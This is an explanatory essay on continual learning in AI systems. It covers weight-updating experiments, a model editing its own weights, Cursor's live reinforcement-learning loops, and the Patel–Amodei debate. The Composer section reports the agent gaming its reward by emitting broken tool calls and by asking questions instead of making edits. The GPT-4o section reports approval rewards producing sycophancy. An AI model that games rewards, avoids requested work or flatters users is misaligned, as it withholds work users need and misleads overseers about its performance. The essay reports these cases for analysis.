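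In the last test, which was the closest to real work, agents carried out linked tasks in an imitation of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. On chains of three tasks, a written playbook raised the score of a model with 32 billion weights from 32% to 47%. Fine-tuning raised the smaller model's score from zero to 40%, but it was trained on a stronger model's successful runs, not its own. On chains of ten tasks, the fine-tuned model scored 6.7%.

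The tests support the paper's view that different kinds of change call for different methods, but they are weaker evidence about self-distillation than they appear to be. In the original SDFT, the teacher is the model with a demonstration in its context, so it has the new information. In this comparison, the teacher was the model from the previous stage, which pulls the student towards what it learned earlier, including information that is now outdated. The comparison also uses the name SDPO for a procedure that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, while Fallah's SDPO learns from written feedback, so the modest result here doesn't contradict the strong one in CLaaS.

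### A model that edits its own weights

All the methods so far use gradients to change the weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, blocked gradients and let the model choose the changes. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights through code. They also gave it its graded answers to practice math problems. The model could run itself up to 20 times per session to test an edit.

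In one session, the model noticed that most of its failures were answers that ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. It compared its internal states for answers that finished with those for answers that didn't, found the direction *u* in which they differed, and weakened what one layer wrote along that direction:

*W* → *W* − 0.05 · *u* · *u*ᵀ · *W*

This changed the layer's weights by less than 1% and raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. The researchers then added a check on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit an edit, and the model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions. The best edit from the other three sessions added 0.5 to the same setting in many layers and raised accuracy by 6.6 points, to 63.8%.

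Fan and colleagues also damaged one block of weights in a copy of the model, which reduced its accuracy from 58.5% to zero. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and limited its extreme values, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33%. Smaller models in the same family couldn't do either task. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit to its own weights that left it unable to solve any test problems.

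Remarkably, a model can find a useful change among billions of weights by reasoning about them. But the edits mainly helped it finish its answers and added no new knowledge of mathematics, so the experiment is closer to tuning than to learning on the job. Each session also started from the original weights, so the eighth session's edit replaced the earlier ones instead of building on them. This leaves open whether a model could improve itself this way many times in a row.

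### Do these methods solve the problem?

Bing Liu, a continual-learning researcher, doubts that these methods work well. He told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and that its developers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". In his view, people still have to feed such systems neatly packaged data and work out carefully which parts of the model to update and when. He also warned that when several learning systems run at once, it becomes hard to tell which one caused a mistake.

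His remark about forgetting is too pessimistic if applied to the whole field. The difference between an 89% loss and an 11% loss is large, even if it comes from a trivia test. His point about data holds up better, as the sources of feedback in these experiments show.

| Experiment | Largest model in the learning sequence | Length of the sequence | What the model learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 1.3 billion weights | 1,000 facts | Prepared statements and paraphrases |
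| Liu, Lu and colleagues | 8 billion | 6 sets of facts | Prepared facts, with rehearsal |
| CLaaS | 8 billion | 100 scenarios | Its own attempts, checked by a program |
| Self-editing | 27 billion | 8 sessions, each from the original weights | Its own answers to graded problems |

CLaaS and the self-editing model generated some of their own training data, which partly answers Liu. But people still chose the tasks and supplied a reliable way to grade them. None of these systems had to identify something worth learning while doing unfamiliar work.

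The sequences are also short compared with a job. An agent that did ten tasks a day would finish 100 scenarios in two weeks. Kongsilp's simulations covered up to a year, but some of the models got worse as they learned from their own mistakes. The roboticist Chris Paxton commented that HOPE seemed "far from use on anything more than toy tasks", since its largest version built from scratch had 1.3 billion weights and Google's Gemini 3 Pro has an estimated trillion. The converted Llama models are somewhat larger, and the model with 27 billion weights is larger still, but none of them is close in size to the largest models in use.

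The opposing view is that continual learning may be in an overhang, where the ingredients for a sudden jump exist but nobody has combined them at full scale. Today's models have vast knowledge in their weights and learn well within a session, and Titans and HOPE offer a partial way to move what a model learns from the context into its weights. If this works in large models and no other obstacle appears, progress could be fast, because the models' other abilities are already strong. Some supporters add that these designs have never had suitable training data. Long training texts are mostly books and documents, which rarely show somebody failing at a task, getting feedback and improving. A company with millions of records of agents at work could supply such examples.

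This argument is right that a lack of large-scale evidence isn't evidence of failure, and companies may have run larger tests without publishing them. The self-editing result also shows that a bigger model can have an ability that small models lack. But the argument assumes that the main obstacle is connecting the context to the weights. The experiments suggest that choosing what to learn is at least as hard, since the same method, GRPO, led the weight-updating methods when its rewards were reliable and got worse when they were noisy. When an investor asked Behrouz how far his results went towards continual learning, he said they might be enough but that he doubted it.

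### Whose experience goes into an update

In each of these experiments, a single model learns from a single stream of lessons. GRPO combines several attempts into one update, but this is the ordinary pooling of training, in which copies with the same weights attempt the same problem. The self-editing sessions produced three separate edits, and the procedure kept the latest one without merging it with the others.

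Some of the designs could be extended to many copies. CLaaS, for example, stores attempts and rewards, which don't have to come from one user. A thousand copies could add to the same store, as long as they all received the new adapter often enough for their attempts to stay current.

Sparse updates might allow copies to learn separately and then merge their changes. If two copies each learned one fact by changing 500 random slots out of a million, they would share an average of 500 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.25 slots, so adding their changes would cause almost no conflict. With a thousand copies, about 39% of the slots changed by any one copy would also be changed by at least one other copy. Real overlaps would be more concentrated because related facts use the same slots, so conflicting corrections would probably still interfere with each other.

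Cursor Tab, a commercial tool that suggests code as programmers type, goes further than these experiments in one respect. Its developer trains one shared model on the reactions of many users and releases new versions throughout the day (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026, *Position*). But an accepted or rejected suggestion is a much simpler signal than an agent would get from a day of varied work.

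## Do any products already train on their own use?

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, retrains two of its models on what users do with them and releases new versions several times a day. One user's session can therefore affect everyone else's copies within hours, but only through the developer's retraining. Other companies also train on their users' conversations, but they release updated models much less often.

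### A reward from every suggestion

Tab, the older of the two systems, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they turn users' reactions into a reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, its expected reward is

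0.75 · *p* − 0.25 · (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best if it shows only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of success. Training moves the weights in the direction

average of [reward × ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*)]

where *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability the model gave to suggestion *a* when the user's code was *s*. Accepted suggestions become more likely and rejected ones less likely.

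The formula holds only if the current version of the model made the suggestions, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to collect fresh reactions. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor releases new versions often mainly because the training method needs fresh data, and users get the updates quickly as a side effect.

The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, assuming they typed as much, and saw far fewer unwanted ones, which makes the product less distracting. But most of the gain came from better judgment about when to show nothing. That is a general habit, so the gain is little evidence of whether the model learned new facts about code.

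### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's other system, is an agent that edits files and runs commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how they train it on live use:

1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions.
2. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards. Cursor keeps the full recipe secret, but part of the reward depends on the edits Composer makes.
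3. The training software calculates from these rewards how to adjust all of the model's weights.
4. The team runs the new version on a set of tests, including tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions, to look for abilities that have got worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. It resembles a very slow step of gradient averaging, with customers supplying the training signal.

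Sending out the new weights takes little of that time. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which runs part of Cursor's infrastructure, says that a full set of weights is about a terabyte. A single training step leaves many weights unchanged, so a file of the differences may be 20 times smaller. It usually reaches a distant data centre in under a minute, and the machines there pause for perhaps 30 seconds to load it. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer, says the live loop uses the same technology. Hinton is therefore right that digital copies can pass on a change very quickly, but working out what the change should be takes longer.

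Cursor also works at a much larger scale than the research experiments. It built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion weights, according to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026). Cassano describes the live updates while discussing Composer 2. If the updates apply to it, they change a model nearly 40 times as large as the 27-billion-weight model that edited its own weights.

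Cursor tested live training on an earlier version, Composer 1.5, in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. With live training, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. The test design is good, but Jackson and colleagues give no underlying rates or margins of error. The two measures of satisfaction are also close to what the loop rewards, so they are better evidence that training raised the score than that it improved the code. Still, whether an edit stays in someone's project is a more demanding standard than whether they click a thumbs-up button.

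No single copy could notice a change of this size in its own work. Suppose 80% of edits had survived before and the rate rose to about 81.8%. Cursor would need nearly 4,000 edits in each group before the gap was twice its standard error. Pooling thousands of sessions can reveal such small patterns.

### Two gaps in the reward

Training on live reactions also taught Composer to exploit mistakes in how Cursor calculated the reward. Originally, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, for instance with a malformed command to read a file. Composer's real attempts at tasks that were too hard tended to earn negative rewards, which made such attempts less likely. Broken calls carried no penalty, so Composer learned to produce them when it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

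The other case was harder to spot. Composer couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A question is often the right response to a vague request, but nothing in the reward pushed Composer back toward editing, so the share of responses with edits fell. The team noticed the decline while monitoring the model and changed the reward to stop it. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but that works as intended because programmers often want no suggestion while they're typing, whereas someone who asks Composer for a change wants it made.

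Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks more likely but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users notice when their work isn't done. This argument is persuasive for tricks that annoy people, but much less reassuring about harmful behaviour that users like, since nobody would complain.

### What happens to one user's correction

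Suppose Monday's user was working in Cursor. The complaint would lower the reward for the answer with the removed command, but a low reward doesn't contain the right command. Composer's next answer did contain it and might earn a high reward. However, the user's correction was already in the context when Composer gave that answer, so the reward would mostly reinforce following corrections, which the model could already do.

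The correction would also be one of many signals. Jackson and colleagues say that live rewards are noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress. If a cycle uses 2 billion tokens and a typical session has 10,000, Monday's session is one of 200,000. In the simple model of averaging with separate lessons, one update moves the prediction on Monday's lesson from 0 to 0.000005. The session then drops out of the training data, because the next update must be trained on reactions to the new version.

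The result is different if many users have the same problem. If 1,000 of the 200,000 sessions in every cycle contained the same lesson, the prediction would pass 0.5 after 139 cycles, or about a month at five hours each. These numbers are illustrative, and a real network can apply what it learns from one case to similar ones. But they show why a loop like this can steadily improve common habits while a discovery by one copy has almost no effect on the others.

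Live training also provides only one attempt at each task, whereas Dzhulgakov says a simulation may provide 16 or 128 to compare. When a live attempt fails, the software can't easily distinguish a bad answer from a very hard task. Cassano calls the live method "pretty inefficient", partly because chips sit idle while Cursor waits for new user reactions.

Users would also abandon a bad model before it could learn from them, so Composer must already be good when Cursor releases it. Composer 2 got most of its skill from further pretraining on code and from reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, where it attempted each task several times. Dzhulgakov describes the live training as a "cherry on top".

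The cycle may get longer as agents improve. Users now usually react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for hours at a time, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user would judge finished work. Cassano expects Cursor will eventually have to lengthen the cycle for this reason, though the team is now trying to shorten it.

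Many users contribute no training data. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company does not train on the data of customers who turn on Privacy Mode. When the mode is off, it may train on customers' prompts, code and actions in the editor. Cursor turns Privacy Mode on by default for large organisations, so its training data mostly excludes their use of the product, as OpenAI's does.

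The team is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Noeri, which announced $110 million in funding in November 2026, advertises a similar approach in *The plural of intelligence*, with specialised models that learn from a company's own work and remain its property. If this approach becomes common, copies may learn more from their use but share less of what they learn.

### Grok's weekly updates

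The largest claim that a frontier developer's model learns from use concerns Grok 4.20, which Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) released as a public beta in February 2026. *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), an article from the news desk of the Tesla accessories shop Basenor, describes a "Rapid Learning Architecture" that updates the model every week based on real-world use. Aigazine lists the steps in the cycle as deploy, collect, learn and validate, with A/B tests before each release.

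Musk said in a post on 18 March, reported by Basenor, that major upgrades to Grok were still arriving every week. A weekly upgrade could come from new instructions, better search tools, or a checkpoint trained on ordinary data, and any of these could be made in response to user feedback without live training on it. The second beta made five specific improvements, including better handling of images, which sounds like normal product development. xAI does not appear to have published a technical account of weight updates from use.

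The company's developer documentation also suggests that model versions are fixed. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs Release Notes* (2026) recorded that in June the documentation listed models with names such as grok-4.20-0309-reasoning, where the number looks like a date in March. A developer who chose that model would presumably keep getting the same weights. The model in the consumer app could still change weekly, but those changes wouldn't reach developers using a fixed version.

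SpaceXAI now has direct access to live training through Cursor, which its parent company owns. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed the acquisition. The two teams had already worked together on Grok 4.5, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July. Musk wrote that "a lot of Cursor data" had gone into the supplementary training of a Grok base model with 1.5 trillion weights, according to a copy of the post on Backlist. If that data included users' sessions, Grok learned from those sessions through an ordinary training run.

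The published accounts of later models also describe ordinary training. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* lists a longer training run, model-generated text, sample solutions from Grok 4.5, and reinforcement learning on prepared tasks. For Grok 4.7, Cursor describes a larger base model and more practice on problems that take many hours. Neither account mentions updates from live use. As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have announced that it continually updates the weights of its main general-purpose model from live use.

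### Training on conversations between releases

For most other products, the companies' terms determine whose conversations can go into the next update or model. OpenAI's default data sharing extends to its paid Plus and Pro plans, and opting out applies only to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Anthropic's *Data usage* says the company trains new models on data from Free, Pro and Max users, including coding sessions, if they have their training setting on. Under Anthropic's *Data policies*, existing users had until 8 October 2025 to choose, and the setting covers only chats they start or resume afterwards. Anthropic doesn't train on work done under its commercial terms unless the customer agrees to provide it.

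Companies can update a model between named releases. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, about one every ten weeks. GitHub works faster on the part of its Copilot coding assistant that, like Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit. It trains dozens of candidate models a month, partly in response to developers' complaints. Its engineers try the candidates in their own work, and the most promising then handle a small share of real requests. People decide what to fix at each stage, so a clear complaint could lead to a targeted change without having to outweigh thousands of other signals.

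### When feedback spread a fault

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025 shows how pooled feedback can make a model worse for everyone. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

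A made-up example shows how such a reward can change a model's behaviour. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If approval counts for a share *w* of the total reward, the two answers earn

honest: 0.9 · (1 − *w*) + 0.6 · *w* = 0.9 − 0.3 · *w*

flattering: 0.6 · (1 − *w*) + 0.8 · *w* = 0.6 + 0.2 · *w*

The honest answer wins when *w* is below 0.6. Above 0.6, every update makes flattery more likely, even though no user gave a false rating and the quality scores haven't changed.

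In its early assessment, OpenAI similarly thought that several changes together had weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the ratings weren't necessarily the only cause. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

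The tests before release failed for a related reason. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, as one would expect of a model trained partly to win approval. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the users had liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night, it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that every copy receives. On Monday it began restoring the earlier weights, which took about 24 hours, so changing the prompt was the faster way to reach all the copies.

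A five-hour cycle would have made the fault harder to contain. OpenAI needed about three days of real use to recognise it, and in that time Cursor could release 14 checkpoints. Each might be only slightly more flattering than the last, so comparing neighbouring versions could easily miss the trend. Faster updates don't make slow harms appear sooner, so a developer that updates several times a day also has to compare new versions with much older ones.

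### How the delays compare

The delays in this table are the times between updates. A particular lesson may take many updates to have an effect, or may never have one.

| Loop | Delay | Signal from users | Who gets the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Tab users |
| Cursor Composer | About 5 hours | Reactions to the agent's edits and answers | Users of the updated Composer model |
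| Grok 4.20 | A week, according to Musk; training on use unconfirmed | Reportedly general user feedback | Probably users of the consumer app |
| GitHub Copilot's edit suggestions | Dozens of candidates a month; GitHub releases only some | Developers' complaints, and acceptance rates in tests | Copilot users |
| GPT-4o updates, 2024–2025 | About 10 weeks on average | Ratings, alongside many other rewards | All ChatGPT users of that model |
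| New OpenAI and Anthropic models | Usually months | Conversations that users allow the company to train on | Everyone who uses the new model, including businesses that shared nothing |

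## Is the lack of continual learning holding AI back?

In 2026, AI models that apparently did not update their weights while working helped prove famous theorems and broke into a hardened test network. The lack of continual learning has therefore not stopped AI from advancing quickly. It probably makes models worse substitutes for experienced employees, who know many things about their workplace that nobody has written down, but few experiments measure how much worse.

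### Patel's case

In 2024, arguments about how far language models could go were often about scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. That August, Patel interviewed Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, mainly about the view that progress comes from computing power, data, and trial and error. Researchers had studied continual learning for decades, mostly in small networks, but it became prominent in the wider debate in June 2025, when Patel published an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website.

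Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to help with his podcast. He wanted models to tidy up transcripts, pick clips to post online and help him write essays, and he rated them 5 out of 10 at these jobs. He accepted that a model may start out better than an average person at many tasks, but he complained that it doesn't get better with feedback. His human editors improved because they noticed small things and thought about what he and the audience liked.

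The models improved within a session after Patel rewrote several bad paragraphs of an essay and showed them his versions, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Summaries were unreliable too. The coding agent Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out why it had been made.

Patel doubts that better notes would fix this, and he uses a saxophone analogy to explain why. A child learns the instrument by blowing into it, listening and adjusting, so no beginner will play well on the first try, however good the written instructions are. Patel repeated the argument in August 2026 in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, writing that AIs can't do whole jobs as well as people if they can only pass notes between sessions.

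In the June essay, Patel also estimated that if AI progress stopped then, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away. He was disagreeing with Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, who had argued that even without further progress, companies could automate these jobs within five years by collecting data on each task. Progress didn't stop, so neither prediction has been tested.

Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added an argument based on the fact that AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this work is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't. This inference is weak because a company with a million customers saves effort by teaching a common skill once, even if each copy could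 learn it in an hour.

Patel anticipated this objection, and his answer is more persuasive. He agrees that it makes sense to train common skills once, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to classify images was a textbook problem. But the model would have to learn how this particular laboratory prepares its slides. Somebody would then have to build another training process for the laboratory's next small task, whereas a person picks up each task from a few comments by a colleague.

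### Amodei's reply

In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei answered that practice environments aren't meant to cover every skill. Early language models trained on narrow collections of text and did badly on anything else. When developers trained them on a broad sample of the internet, they began to generalise and could do things nobody had taught them, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices in a way that roughly fitted a line through the data. Amodei expects reinforcement learning on many kinds of tasks to have the same effect.

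The rest of what a model needs for a job could come from its context window. Amodei pointed out that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read, and described learning within a session as a somewhat weaker and shorter-lived version of human learning on the job. He thought broad training and long contexts might be enough to produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He expected them to get at least most of the way there and to earn AI companies trillions of dollars.

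Amodei's best evidence came from programming. A new employee may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a coding agent reads it at the start of a task. Amodei said that unfamiliarity with the code was not high on the list of complaints he saw about Claude Code, and that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote any code themselves.

Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code is an external memory. Few other jobs have such a complete written record. Amodei took this as support for his own view, since it means a model can do without months of experience wherever the relevant information is available. Patel's video editor spends months learning his taste, but a model could watch the earlier interviews, study the history of edits, read viewers' comments and ask the staff questions.

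The disagreement is therefore about how much of the knowledge a job requires is already recorded or could easily be. Staff can answer questions only about knowledge they are aware of having. An editor may cut a pause because it feels too long, but have no rule that a model could read.

Context length matters too. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Someone who did nothing but read for six months of full-time work, about 1,000 hours, would get through 20 million tokens. At the 328 kilobytes per token of Llama 3 70B, a context that long would need 6.6 terabytes of memory for one session. Newer designs need less memory, and most employees read far less than 20 million tokens in six months. But employees also practise, watch and listen, which can produce much more data than reading. Amodei called longer contexts an engineering problem rather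 than a research problem.

Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers, working on projects they knew well, felt faster with AI but were about 20% slower. Amodei said the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable, and estimated that coding models made its overall work 15% to 20% faster. The study tested older tools, and Anthropic sells the newer ones, so neither figure is a good guide to how much local knowledge matters now.

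### Is something else the limit?

In his reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job is very useful but thought something else limited AI on most tasks. In programming, AI systems still did worse than people given three hours, usually because the systems handled long tasks poorly or became confused. He thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably handle Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had turned this into an easy-to-use product.

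Those other limits have since eased considerably. In January, Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog that scores its own AI forecasts, predicted how long a software task models would be able to complete half the time. By early March, the prediction already looked clearly too low. If Patel is right, missing local knowledge should cause a growing share of the remaining failures as models get better at long tasks. Greenblatt's objection was therefore stronger in 2025 than it is now.

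*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that better notes could be enough for most purposes. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, goes further in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, arguing that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the path AI is on. He calls it "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that distracts clever people. According to Transformer, he thinks scaling existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

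The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Transformer also quotes, believes that models could transform the economy even if they stayed roughly as they were in 2025, without continual learning. Companies would reorganise work around what the models could do. They already spend far more on training people than most have spent on adapting AI. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and several years of residency, and many other employees aren't profitable for years. Patel's hundred hours are few by comparison. But a new editor would probably have learned more in that time, and Patel is concerned about that difference in efficiency.

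Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel in a November 2025 interview, calling the emphasis on continual learning "important and correct". He said that people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and make up for this by learning throughout life. He pictures superintelligence as something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little and then learns to be a programmer or a doctor.

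Sutskever, however, considers another weakness more fundamental. He says that models generalise dramatically worse than people, which limits how much they learn from any experience, whether in training or on the job. If so, updating their weights every day would help only a little until they learned more from each example. The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" will still be missing.

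*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring artificial general intelligence by comparing AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. One of them is long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, though both scored zero on this ability. A model could reach 90% without it. The total doesn't show how much the lack of continual learning matters in practice, because it adds the abilities together, while a job may require all of them at once.

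Much of this disagreement comes from people having different outcomes in mind. The lack of continual learning could keep AI from making scientific achievements, replacing employees, or causing serious harm, and the evidence from 2026 is different for each.

### Scientific achievements

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he found it with Claude. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

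Earlier that month, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how far quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* says the company's research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

No public evidence shows that either system updated its weights during the work. Three days is little time for retraining, especially for a startup using another company's model. The Riemann hypothesis work is less clear, because Anthropic could have trained Claude further between attempts. But no frontier developer appears to have announced continual weight updates for its main model, so it is more likely that both systems worked with fixed weights.

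Mathematics suits a model with fixed weights even better than programming does. Almost everything a mathematician needs to know is in print, and the work produces text. The original proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At ten tokens a line, that is 170 million tokens, far more than fits in any context window. But once Lean has checked a result, a model needs only its statement, which may be a few lines long. The file works as an external memory with no false notes, unlike the memories most agents have to use. People or models can also shorten such a record afterwards. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* confirmed a later version of 76,000 lines, or about 760,000 tokens by the same estimate, which would fit in one large window.

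These results don't contradict Patel's claim about jobs, but they weaken another of his arguments. In his December 2025 essay, he found it implausible that an automated AI researcher without a child's ability to learn could work out how human-like learning works, which people had been trying to do for most of a century. Models have now solved a problem that people had struggled with for 167 years, so a system evidently doesn't need to learn on the job to make a major discovery.

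Unlike in mathematics, no program can certify that an idea in AI research is correct. Researchers run expensive, noisy experiments and gradually develop a sense of which ones are worth running. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) sets up a test of whether agents can do something similar. Each task is a small machine-learning project in which the agent proposes ideas, edits and runs code, and chooses a final solution within a fixed budget. The test measures whether experience from earlier projects changes where the agent starts, what it explores and how well it does.

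### Replacing employees

The best evidence on local knowledge comes from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026). Its tasks contain patterns that a model can't know from training and has to discover as it works. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing names and inconsistent formats. For example, prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may make up to 15 queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, making some of what the agent has learned wrong.

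To separate learning from general ability, the researchers ran every system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting fresh on each question. They then calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in its context window, had an average gain of 25.4% across six tasks. Gain is the improvement from experience divided by the largest improvement possible. For example, a system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. The more expensive Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, so a stronger model didn't clearly learn more from experience.

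The researchers also tried several ways of storing experience with the same model, GPT-5.4:

| How the system kept its experience | Average gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | 20.1% (± 9.1) | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories automatically | 20.2% (± 5.9) | $18.30 |
| Codex, a coding agent that summarises long sessions | 14.6% | $27.20 |
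| ACE, which updates a written playbook | 8.6% (± 2.5) | $62.80 |
| A notepad that the model edits itself | 7.8% (± 3.0) | $14.30 |

None of the special memory systems clearly beat the simplest method, which was to keep everything. This partly supports Lambert. But it also weakens the case that notes can replace months of experience, because a history that long wouldn't fit in the context window. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often read too much into the latest result, or held on to early mistakes even when feedback contradicted them.

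The amount learned also varied widely around the average. Learning was clearest in predicting sales and in tracking which radio channels were in use, where an agent had to remember transmitters that had gone quiet. Sonnet learned almost nothing from experience in poker, in studies of disease or in work on a codebase. The codebase result is weak evidence for Amodei's view. A model that can read the code has less need of experience, but the researchers chose tasks on which models started well below the maximum, so there should have been more to learn.

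These figures don't compare models with employees. Experts confirmed that the patterns were learnable, but no people did the tasks, and a person might also fall well short of the maximum. The sequences were short, at most 90 steps in the radio-channel task, and the researchers didn't test any methods that update weights. Several newer models have come out since.

*Continual Learning Exam* uses more realistic work but isolates learning less well. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five linked assignments. In one task, an agent helps a team that uses an old version of a computer chip design. It compares the old version with the latest one, investigates a faulty counter, adapts a fix, gets the design through a security review, and writes a notice for customers, using findings from earlier assignments. The agents can keep notes, but their weights stay fixed. An agent has to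 pass each assignment to reach the next.

The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 48% of all assignments when it could revise its work once after feedback. It completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. Strict grading could account for many of the failures, so these scores don't directly measure how badly models learn. An assignment has about 27 requirements on average, and the agent must meet every one to pass. If it met each requirement 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only 58% of assignments even if it remembered everything.

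The results for each stage don't suggest that a lack of learning is the main problem either. Opus 5 passed the first assignment in 103 tasks. It then passed 66% of the second assignments it reached, 69% of the third, 85% of the fourth and 70% of the fifth. If it were failing mainly because it couldn't build on earlier work, it should do worse in later stages, where more depends on that work. But the tasks it carried to the fourth stage were probably easier for it to begin with, which could hide such a decline. A clearer test would run the same agent with its notes erased before each task. The paper proposes this comparison but doesn't include it.

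Even if models never learn local knowledge, companies may need fewer employees. Suppose a model can do a share *s* of someone's work once that person has briefed it, and that briefing it and checking the result take a fraction *b* of the time the work itself would take. Each person can then produce

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s* · *b*)

times as much as before. With *s* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3, this is about 2.3, so a company could do the same work with fewer than half as many people. If the model learned on the job and needed less explanation each month, *b* might fall to 0.05, and each person could produce 4.2 times as much. Continual learning would make a large difference here, but so does the model without it. Patel's estimate that less than 25% of employment would go corresponds to a value of *s* below about 0.36 if *b* is 0.3 and the amount of work stays the same. The crux is therefore how much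 of white-collar work a well-briefed model can do, as well as whether it learns.

Patel thinks the market already shows the limits of current models. Companies pay workers tens of trillions of dollars a year, even though hiring is slow and risky. He argues that if a model were as useful as a good employee, companies would rush to use it, because it could read all their messages in minutes. He therefore calls blaming slow adoption a "cope", an excuse for abilities that models lack.

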